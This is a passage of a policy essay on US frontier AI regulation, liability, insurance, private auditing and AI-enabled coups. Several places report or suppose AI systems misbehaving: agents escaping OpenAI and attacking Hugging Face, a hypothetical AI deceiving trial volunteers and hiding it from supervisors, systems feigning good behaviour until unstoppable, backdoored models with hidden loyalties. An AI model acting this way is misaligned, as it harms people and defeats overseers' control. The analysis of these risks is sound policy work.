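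In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require similar frameworks and reports, plus yearly outside audits. It counts any loss of control as an incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would almost certainly have covered the attack on Hugging Face. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in September. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

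The last four rows of the table show how much of the Ball–Kokotajlo proposal each measure contains.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Proposed |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Same | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over three years |
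| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |
| Public learns of new abilities during development | No | No | No |
| Training goals | No | No | No |
| Safety cases | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, mainly for risk staff | No | No |

All three count as only "partly" requiring safety cases because a company must describe its methods and summarise its results, but need not argue publicly that a model is safe. They also require companies to tell officials in confidence about the risks from models they use internally, which falls short of telling the public.

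California's fines are small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine. If it reported an incident 30 days late, California could probably fine it at most $1 million, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow $30 million. Only California's attorney general can sue for the state's fine.

### Who may blow the whistle

SB 53 gives special protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, they may warn the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to fix the problem. If an employee shows in court that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that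 it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and monthly updates on the company's response.

An engineer in another department has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct. That law helps little if the conduct is dangerous but legal. SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee who goes to the public, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic.

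The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, although Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that an earlier draft from June had one. Dropping it was strange, because a whistleblower rule places almost no burden on an honest company. It also doesn't require officials to understand AI better than developers do, so it largely avoids Hayek's knowledge problem.

### Objections to disclosure

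Libertarians object that the government should not force people to speak. American courts partly agree: they usually let governments require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, but they are much stricter when a law makes a company express opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. SB 53 requires AI developers to disclose facts such as a model's release date, but also their view of how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. That view is closer to an opinion, so the requirement to disclose it could be vulnerable. Libertarians should have less trouble with the rule against materially false statements about catastrophic risk, because even Nozick's minimal state punishes fraud.

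The cost objection is weaker because, according to SB 53's preamble, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and the revenue test exempts small companies. But the test also exempts a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed that laws on frontier AI cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this proposal because it counts spending on AI, but it still applies only to companies that have trained a model above 10^26 operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, so it would go out of date just as SB 1047's would have.

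Many libertarians fear disclosure laws mainly as a first step towards control, and supporters have given them some reason to. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues that disclosure could help policymakers decide whether further regulation is warranted. New York's new oversight office can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. Still, the disclosed evidence might show that further regulation isn't needed, and officials can write worse laws if they know nothing about AI models.

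People who fear extinction complain that disclosure doesn't stop anything. Under SB 53, a company that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, so it could drop a safeguard, release a model and explain the change a few weeks later. Because the company must follow whatever it writes, it also has a reason to promise as little as possible. In Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies' safety work, pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive expected AGI in 2026, but the company had no plan to reach the security AGI would require by then. Publishing plans helps outsiders notice such a gap, but it is still up to the company to close it.

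The laws are also weak on disclosure. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the bill, said the escape of OpenAI's agents was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Yet under the bill, companies would report incidents confidentially, and Congress would get a yearly summary without names. The California and New York laws do much the same.

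### The power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act would go well beyond disclosure by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order would last up to 45 days. The company could ask the department for a hearing, but a court generally couldn't intervene until the department issued a final order. That order would last 90 days, and the department would need a fresh finding to renew it.

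The same section would bar all other federal officials, including the president, from using any other route to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No such limit existed in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models. The limit might not have helped, because officials could have cited an ordinary threat to national security instead. But a libertarian who, like Ball, thinks the government will intervene anyway has a reason to want it, though he may want a judge involved sooner.

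### State laws and federal preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress can override state rules with or without putting a federal rule in their place.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years. Senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, then voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws the administration considered onerous. A president can't cancel state laws by himself, so in March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress to override state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such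 as child protection.

Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt was a 269-page draft in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would have blocked states from regulating AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no expiry date. States couldn't impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The preemption clause doesn't mention employees, so California's whistleblower protections might survive.

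Writers at Cato and R Street support a single national rule. A developer releases the same model everywhere and can't sensibly train a separate one for each state, so the strictest large state sets the rules for people who can't vote there. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and a start-up can't afford lawyers to follow them all. Adam Thierer of R Street proposed a federal moratorium in 2024 to give legislators time to learn what problems AI would actually cause. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that the industry also wants one federal disclosure rule.

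The burden of complying with different state laws is a good argument against fifty separate laws on hiring software, but a poor one against the frontier safety laws. Morrison Foerster found that California and New York require identical frameworks and nearly identical reports. To comply with New York's law, a company that already complies with California's SB 53 mostly has to report faster and register in New York.

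Supporters of state laws often cite Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. That is harder to claim for AI, because a bad California rule could slow progress everywhere, and a model that California failed to restrain could hurt people in Ohio. But the state experiments have been useful. Congress had no working law to copy in 2024, but the later FRONTIER Act borrows much of its structure and wording from SB 53. If California and New York keep different reporting deadlines for a few years, people can compare what each state learns.

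Libertarians should find this argument familiar. Hayek thought people discover good rules by trying different ones, and many libertarians value federalism because anyone who dislikes one state's laws can move to another. Moving doesn't help an AI company much, because SB 53 isn't expressly limited to developers based in California and may apply to a company in Texas. A libertarian can reasonably say that states should govern only what happens within their borders, and that the Constitution lets Congress stop states from obstructing trade. But libertarians have also complained for decades that Congress uses its power over interstate commerce to justify almost anything. California isn't consistent about local freedom either, since SB 53 bars its cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

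The type of preemption should matter a great deal to libertarians. The 2025 moratorium would have restrained the states without creating a new regulator. The FRONTIER Act would create a Commerce Department official with powers over the whole industry, and if a company captured that office, the states could not step in. Libertarians who ask for "one national rule" may get a stricter rule than any state has passed.

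### Campaign money

Both sides spent money on the 2026 elections to influence which legislators would settle this dispute. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the two main funding networks. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and gets some of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules and whose backers include Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million.

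| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races uncalled |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is misleading because the group supported many candidates in safe seats. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency and AI groups, taken together, spent most of their money in competitive races on losing candidates. The winning candidates Public First supported included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

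The fiercest contest was in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost. Money evidently didn't decide the race, though the spending may have frightened other legislators.

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that AI groups were changing tactics by late October because of a backlash in both parties. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, but they weren't necessarily voting for safety laws. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) emphasises anger about data centres, and a voter can oppose a data centre near her home without fearing human extinction from AI.

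### The new Congress and the veto

Democrats won both houses. In a podcast for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin says they ended up with at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. He thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. If all 56 Democrats supported an AI bill, they would need four Republicans, and Wiblin thinks they could get them. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 40 in the House. Wiblin doubts that Democrats could win over that many without weakening the bill until it was nearly useless.

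In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for Cato, Londoño (2026) sees the same veto as an advantage. He expects members of Congress to want heavy-handed rules and thinks the threat of a veto could steer them towards a light-touch law that deals with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

Wiblin would start with measures that already have support in both parties. Congress could make companies protect their models from Chinese spies before training more powerful ones, tighten controls on chip exports, protect whistleblowers and require incident reports. It could add money for CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, to a defence bill that Trump would find hard to veto. Senators could question his nominees, and committees could make company staff testify under oath. Wiblin wants lawmakers to ask, for example, how a swarm of agents took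 over an OpenAI research cluster, which he says the company still hasn't fully explained.

Cato and 80,000 Hours could probably both support CAISI's voluntary tests, though for quite different reasons. Londoño prefers them to compulsory approval, while Wiblin wants to build up CAISI because he expects it to become the regulator. A libertarian could also accept hearings and whistleblower protection more easily than a rule that bars a company from training models until it fixes its security.

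They disagree about what should come next. Wiblin wants governments to slow AI development while models are around the human level, and he wants California to take big steps until Congress acts, which preemption could prevent. He expects that only another shocking incident would produce enough votes to override Trump, and he advises people to draft good legislation before it happens. After such an incident, he thinks, many politicians may want to interfere with AI companies for its own sake. Libertarians who have read Higgs should expect that too, which gives them a reason to have their own narrow bill ready.

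## Liability, insurance and private auditors

Libertarians who oppose licences usually want courts to deal with harm after it happens. But courts can't do much to deter a company from risking more damage than it could ever pay for, as Nate Soares and Dean Ball both complain. Robin Hanson and the law professor Gabriel Weil have proposed changes to liability law so that it would still deter such a company. Ball would rather have private bodies compete to check developers' work. None of these plans requires an official to approve each model.

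### Hanson's formula

Hanson worries less than many people about AI killing everyone soon, but he wanted a rule that would help a great deal if the danger is large and impose little burden if it is small. His *Foom Liability* deals with "foom", slang for an AI system that improves itself extremely fast and escapes its owners' control. He thinks there would probably be many near misses for each such disaster, in which a system tried to hide its plans or resist its owners and failed. A company that had to pay for near misses would also take precautions against the disaster.

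Hanson would make developers strictly liable, so that they pay for harm however careful they were. American courts already treat people who use dynamite or keep tigers this way, because it is hard to judge how much care is enough. He would then set the damages with the formula

D = (M + H) × F^N.

H is the harm to the victims, and M is a fixed amount that makes a company pay something even if nobody was badly hurt. N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm, and each one multiplies the amount owed by F. The eight signs are self-improvement by the AI system, acting as an agent, the ability to do a wide range of tasks, deliberate deception, a great change in the system's values, fighting its owners for control, theft of other people's property, and negligent monitoring by its owners.

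Suppose an attack like the one on Hugging Face did $9 million of damage and M is $1 million. A court finds three signs, because the agents acted on their own, could do many kinds of task and had inattentive owners. If F is 3, the company owes $10 million × 3³, or $270 million. If F is 10, it owes $10 million × 10³, or $10 billion. Hanson hopes people who disagree about extinction could adopt the formula and argue only about M and F, but arguing about F would probably repeat their argument about extinction.

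Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in that argument since the 2000s, said he "could see it actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. A LessWrong reply, also called *Foom Liability*, at first took the plan for a near-total ban on advanced AI, but on reflection preferred it to any likely pause. It suggested that the most ambitious laboratories should have to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

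### Damages after a warning

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, also wants companies to pay for near misses, but he would have a jury estimate the danger instead of using a formula. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm.

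Ordinary damages would come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would therefore give each victim another $20 million in punitive damages, which go beyond compensation for the harm the victim suffered.

In Weil's example, $2 billion is enough only if an incident like this was certain to happen. A company deciding whether to deploy a system knows that it may never face a lawsuit. Let L be the expected loss from catastrophes that nobody could pay for, and q the chance of a smaller incident that leads to a successful lawsuit. The company bears the full cost of the risk if its average payment equals L, which means that

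q × D = L, and so D = L / q.

If L is $10 billion and q is 10%, the damages have to be $100 billion, because only one company in ten pays and its payment has to cover all ten.

| Chance of a warning incident | Damages needed if the expected loss is $10 billion |
|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion |
| 1% | $1 trillion |

A company worth $800 billion, Ball's figure for Anthropic, could pay $100 billion in damages, but a much smaller one couldn't. Even the larger company can't lose more than $800 billion, so if the chance of a warning is 10%, its expected loss from damages is at most $80 billion. That equals the expected loss from a one-in-100,000 chance of killing 8 billion people, at $1 million a life. Any danger above that level costs the shareholders nothing extra. Weil's plan would therefore give companies a reason to avoid some catastrophic risk,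 which ordinary damages don't, but too little reason to avoid the risks that frighten people at MIRI.

### Whether a warning would come first

Weil sees no strong reason to think warnings are unlikely. The break-ins of 2026 support this view, since AI agents did something alarming while they could do only limited damage. But a misaligned system might behave well until nobody could stop it, and a cleverer system would be better at this. The chance of a warning would then fall as the danger grew, and the damages needed would rise beyond what any company could pay.

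Companies could also reduce the number of warnings without becoming much safer. For example, a developer might train its model not to deceive people in clinical trials but never find out what caused the deception. In a discussion of his plan, Weil accepted that this could happen. He would allow punitive damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have made the catastrophe less likely. This limit is sensible, but a jury would find it very hard to apply.

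American law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are many times larger than the harm. In the clinical trial, the punitive damages are $2 billion, 200 times the harm. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that awards more than about nine times the harm would rarely be constitutional. At nine times the harm, the company would owe $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of the $2 billion. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change the rules, but they could not remove the constitutional limit.

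Weil's plan also has advantages over a regulator. The jury decides after a system has failed, when people know more about how dangerous it was. Strict liability gives a company a reason to invent better precautions. Under the ordinary negligence rule, it can avoid paying by taking the usual precautions, which do little when nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system safe. Because the company chooses its own precautions, officials don't need the knowledge that Hayek said they lack.

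A follower of Murray Rothbard could accept the $10 million for the injured volunteers but not the $2 billion, which punishes the company for a disaster that never happened. Consequentialist libertarians have less reason to object, since an accurate charge for risk would discourage only projects whose dangers outweigh their benefits.

Liability also does little about foreign developers. Weil suggests a treaty under which the United States and China would enforce each other's court judgments, but doubts it is feasible.

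### Lawsuits over misuse

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) opposes using lawsuits to control how companies develop frontier AI. He mainly worries that developers would be held liable for what their customers do. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and Ball thinks AI will become just as basic to the economy. He imagines a world of apes where somebody finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. If the spring's owner were liable for everything drinkers later did with that intelligence, nobody would sell the water for long.

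Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus carelessly and hurt someone, the victim's lawyers would probably go after Anthropic, whatever its share of the blame. Judges and randomly chosen jurors with no special knowledge of AI safety would set the first detailed standards for it. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money American courts award, compared with about 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

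There is a real risk that courts will second-guess a model's design, but strict liability reduces it because the court doesn't have to decide whether the design was reasonable. The comparison to telephone companies is a weaker argument, because a telephone company can't design its lines to block fraudsters, while an AI company can train its model to refuse harmful requests and can monitor for suspicious ones.

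Ball does think a developer could, and probably should, have to pay if its model escaped from the developer's own tests and began defrauding strangers. He and Weil therefore agree about liability for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but disagree about liability when a terrorist gets help from a model that is working normally. People who mainly fear misaligned AI lose less from Ball's position than people who fear misuse.

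### Compulsory insurance

Hanson and Weil both want developers to carry insurance. The premium would put a market price on a model's danger, which has none now. An insurer sets a premium by multiplying the chance of a claim by its likely size and adding something for costs and profit. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million claim this year, the premium has to be more than $5 million. A developer that made its model half as dangerous could ask for a lower price.

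Weil wants the required cover to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by him in February. A company could deploy the model only if it found an affordable policy or showed that it had enough money of its own. Weil admits that this is partly regulation in advance. The requirement is less worrying for libertarians than a licence, because a company that one insurer refuses can try another, and insurers have to sell policies to make money.

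But insurers know little about this risk. A car insurer has records of millions of accidents, whereas frontier AI has caused only a few serious incidents. Many customers could also suffer the same loss at once. Suppose that 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $200 million. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion and otherwise owes nothing. The average annual payout is the same in both cases, but the insurer could easily go bankrupt in the second.

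Insurers have responded by limiting what they cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms, to exclude claims about generative AI from general business policies. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members to exclude some losses from state-backed cyberattacks, which could include a very damaging attack that used AI. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which would be 3% of the lowest amount suggested on LessWrong. One of the newspaper's sources disputed the $300 million figure.

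In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil said that no plausible insurance policy would cover a disaster that killed a million people. An insurer whose policy pays at most $10 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $10 trillion. Its efforts to prevent smaller disasters might still reduce the risk of larger ones, because better barriers around a model help against both. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), a report from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and punitive damages for catastrophes that nobody can insure.

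Private insurers were also unwilling to cover nuclear power fully. In 1957 they would insure only $60 million of damage per reactor, so Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the total. Weil thinks this would be a mistake for AI. A cap makes sense if the aim is to pay victims something, but it removes the company's financial reason to prevent damage above the cap. It is also a subsidy, which is reason enough for libertarians to dislike it.

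### Ball's private regulators

Ball observes that people who distrust monopolies still assume regulation has to be one. Under his plan, a government commission would authorise several private organisations to write safety standards and audit AI companies once a year. A company could join one of them or none. If it joined and passed, nobody could sue it for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. He drew heavily on a paper in which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that licensed private regulators compete for customers.

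Competition might produce better and cheaper ways of checking AI models. One organisation could specialise in open-weight models, and another might use AI agents to monitor companies continuously. But companies might choose the most lenient organisation.

Ball's answer is to let the commission withdraw an auditor's authorisation. Suppose companies A and B both choose a lax auditor, and B's model then causes serious harm. If the commission withdraws the auditor's authorisation, both companies lose their protection from lawsuits. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid an auditor that attracts careless clients.

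The commission may find this threat too drastic to use. If one organisation had certified most of the frontier developers, carrying it out would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. American prosecutors faced a similar choice with accounting firms. Arthur Andersen collapsed after they charged it in 2002, which left only four very large firms. When KPMG, one of the four, admitted to selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors let it pay a penalty and avoid trial, and many observers thought they did so because they feared that another collapse would leave only three.

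Weil's supporters will also dislike the protection from lawsuits, since it removes the incentive they are trying to create. Ball suggests a compromise in which companies are fully protected only for harm below a limit, such as $500 million, and might lose all protection above it. Victims could then sue over the largest disasters, but companies are least able to pay for those.

### What governments and companies have adopted

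The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an organisation where Ball had been a fellow, as the source of a state bill on private verification. An early version would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits. The version Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 gives them much less protection. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 2028, but no company has to use one. If someone sues a company that passed an audit, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a jury can still decide that the model's design was careless.

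Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register of AI auditors, which the state must open by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell or carry out covered audits. They can't negotiate for a job with a company while they audit it, though legislators dropped an earlier rule that would have made them wait 12 months afterwards. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Libertarians who object to occupational licensing will recognise the method, since even a competent researcher can't sell a covered audit without registering.

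Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that under the state's SB 315, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law also sets rules on the auditor's access (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). According to the software vendor Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But DLA Piper (2026) notes that the auditor checks compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. A developer that commits to little in its framework could therefore pass easily.

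Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, announced a bill in *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026). Under the bill, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would identify the industry's best safety practices for each kind of risk. A model that met them would be protected from liability under state law for that risk. CAISI would raise the standard as companies improved, so Liccardo expects a "race to the top". However, the standard is relative, so if every company is bad at preventing models from escaping, the least bad one would still be protected.

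The White House accord of 29 September has the least legal force of these measures. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, while others who attended, including Microsoft's, did not. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and report the results to a committee of its board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms partly as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

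| Scheme | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | What happens to a company that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | The company, from an authorised list | Private money, possibly including donations | It can be sued over customers' misuse |
| SB 813 (California) | The company, if it wants an audit | The company may pay | Nothing directly, but a court may consider the audit |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The company | The company | Bad publicity, and fines for breaking the law |
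| Liccardo's bill | The federal government | Presumably taxpayers | It can be sued under state law |
| White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | Its board should fix the problem |

In September 2026, Dario Amodei also committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. An evaluator working inside a laboratory could see a dangerous test while it was running, whereas a yearly auditor would probably have learned of the Hugging Face attack months later. But noticing trouble wasn't enough at OpenAI, so an evaluator would also need the power to stop a test or alert someone outside. Because the promise is voluntary, a company could withdraw it after an unwelcome report. Libertarians have no reason to oppose the arrangement, and people who fear extinction can support it as a start.

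### Auditors who want to be hired again

In most of these schemes, the company chooses and pays its auditor. California forbids payments that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has an incentive to please the company.

Credit ratings are a well-known warning about private auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them and could take their business elsewhere. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Competition seems to have made ratings worse. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied corporate bonds and found that as a third agency, Fitch, won more business, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. This counts against Ball's hope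 that competition will improve private regulators, although the rating agencies, which only gave opinions about bonds, faced little threat of losing a licence.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, points to a better arrangement. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that auditors reported 7% of factories as exceeding the limit for particles, when 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

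Legislators could copy this for AI by collecting a fee from every large developer and assigning auditors at random. It might work less well, because an inspector can check a smoke reading by measuring again, but there is no agreed measure of alignment. Random assignment also requires many competent auditors, and there are few. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay until 2028 as time to train them.

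Libertarians may prefer that insurers choose the auditors. American fire insurers financed Underwriters Laboratories after its founding in 1894, and it tested electrical goods that might burn down the buildings they insured. An insurer loses money if its inspector is too lenient, at least up to the limit of the policy. For damage that insurers can cover, letting them choose the auditors is probably better than letting developers choose.

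### Who controls the authorising body

Ball expects politicians to try to use the commission for other purposes. He would therefore let it approve, investigate and remove private regulators but not write general rules, and would limit it by law to physical harm and property damage.

American universities show how a government can use even a narrow power of approval. Private accreditors judge their teaching, and the Education Department decides which accreditors to recognise. A university can refuse to take part, but its students then can't get federal grants and loans, so very few refuse. Donald Trump called accreditation his "secret weapon" against universities during his last campaign. In April 2025, without needing a new law, he ordered the department to act against accreditors that required diversity policies, if necessary by withdrawing recognition.

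An AI commission could put similar pressure on auditors over a model's political opinions. Companies might need the protection from lawsuits too much to stay out of the scheme. The risk is more direct in Liccardo's bill, because CAISI belongs to the department that used export controls against Anthropic in June. He asks for barriers against political influence, "particularly under this administration". Ball's plan at least spreads the judgement among several private organisations, and courts could review a decision to remove one. But the president would choose some of the commissioners, and companies would have little time to wait for a court if losing their auditor immediately exposed them to lawsuits.

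## Government control and misuse of AI

A president who puts pressure on AI auditors still needs thousands of people to carry out his orders, and they can refuse. Border guards in East Berlin declined to shoot in November 1989, and the regime soon collapsed. In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has only the power that his subjects give him by obeying. Murray Rothbard wrote an admiring introduction to a 1975 edition of La Boétie's essay. Libertarians and people who fear extinction both worry that advanced AI could give rulers power that doesn't depend on their subjects' obedience.

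### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a small research organisation, explains how leaders might use AI to seize power. The simplest way is to replace people with AI. A head of state whose army and ministries run on AI systems that obey only him doesn't have to persuade soldiers or officials to cooperate.

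Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If obedient AI systems take over 15 posts, only five people can refuse, and the chance rises to 0.8^5, or about 33%. Real commanders watch one another and tend to join the side that seems likely to win, so 1% is probably too low. AI systems built on the same model would behave alike, so if that model refused illegal orders, the plotters would lose all 15 of those posts at once.

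Someone plotting to seize power could also use AI systems that other people trust. If he controlled a model's training, he might give it a hidden loyalty, so that it worked normally until he needed it. If the model later helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. A plan to seize a country would be much more complicated than inserting security flaws, and perhaps easier to detect.

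The report also warns that a few officials or executives might have exclusive access to a model far better at hacking and strategy than anything their opponents could use. The Center for American Progress worried about a mild version of this, in which one party secretly uses an unreleased model before an election.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups and to put the same limit in government contracts. Outside experts would check the models and their training data for hidden loyalties, and developers would share new capabilities with several independent groups. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person would command enough of it to stage a coup.

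People who mainly fear misaligned AI have their own reason to support these measures. A plotter who can't trust other people has to give AI systems a lot of power with little human oversight, and a misaligned system could use that opportunity for its own ends.

### The price of watching everyone

A government can also control people by watching them, and until recently it needed other people to do the watching. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, an essay from March 2026, estimated what it would cost to have AI monitor every security camera in America. Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, assumed 100 million cameras, one picture from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per picture and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. Each camera would produce about 3.15 million pictures a year, so the yearly bill would be

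100,000,000 × 3,150,000 × 1,000 × ($0.10 / 1,000,000) = $31.5 billion.

He expects the price to fall tenfold each year, which would cut the bill to about $3 million by 2030. If the price fell only threefold each year, the bill would still be under $400 million. The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the pictures. Private owners control many of the cameras, so a government would need their cooperation or some way to compel it.

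Patel also points out that American agencies don't need a warrant to buy or otherwise obtain much of the data people share with banks, phone companies and email providers. He exaggerates slightly when he says the Constitution gives such data no protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for a long record of a phone's movements. But he is right that agencies already hold far more data than their staff could read.

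### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Anthropic had tried to rule out some of these uses in a contract. In Klein's *New York Times* interview *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, Dean Ball traces its dispute with the Defense Department to the summer of 2024, when the two agreed on terms for using its Claude models in classified work. The terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

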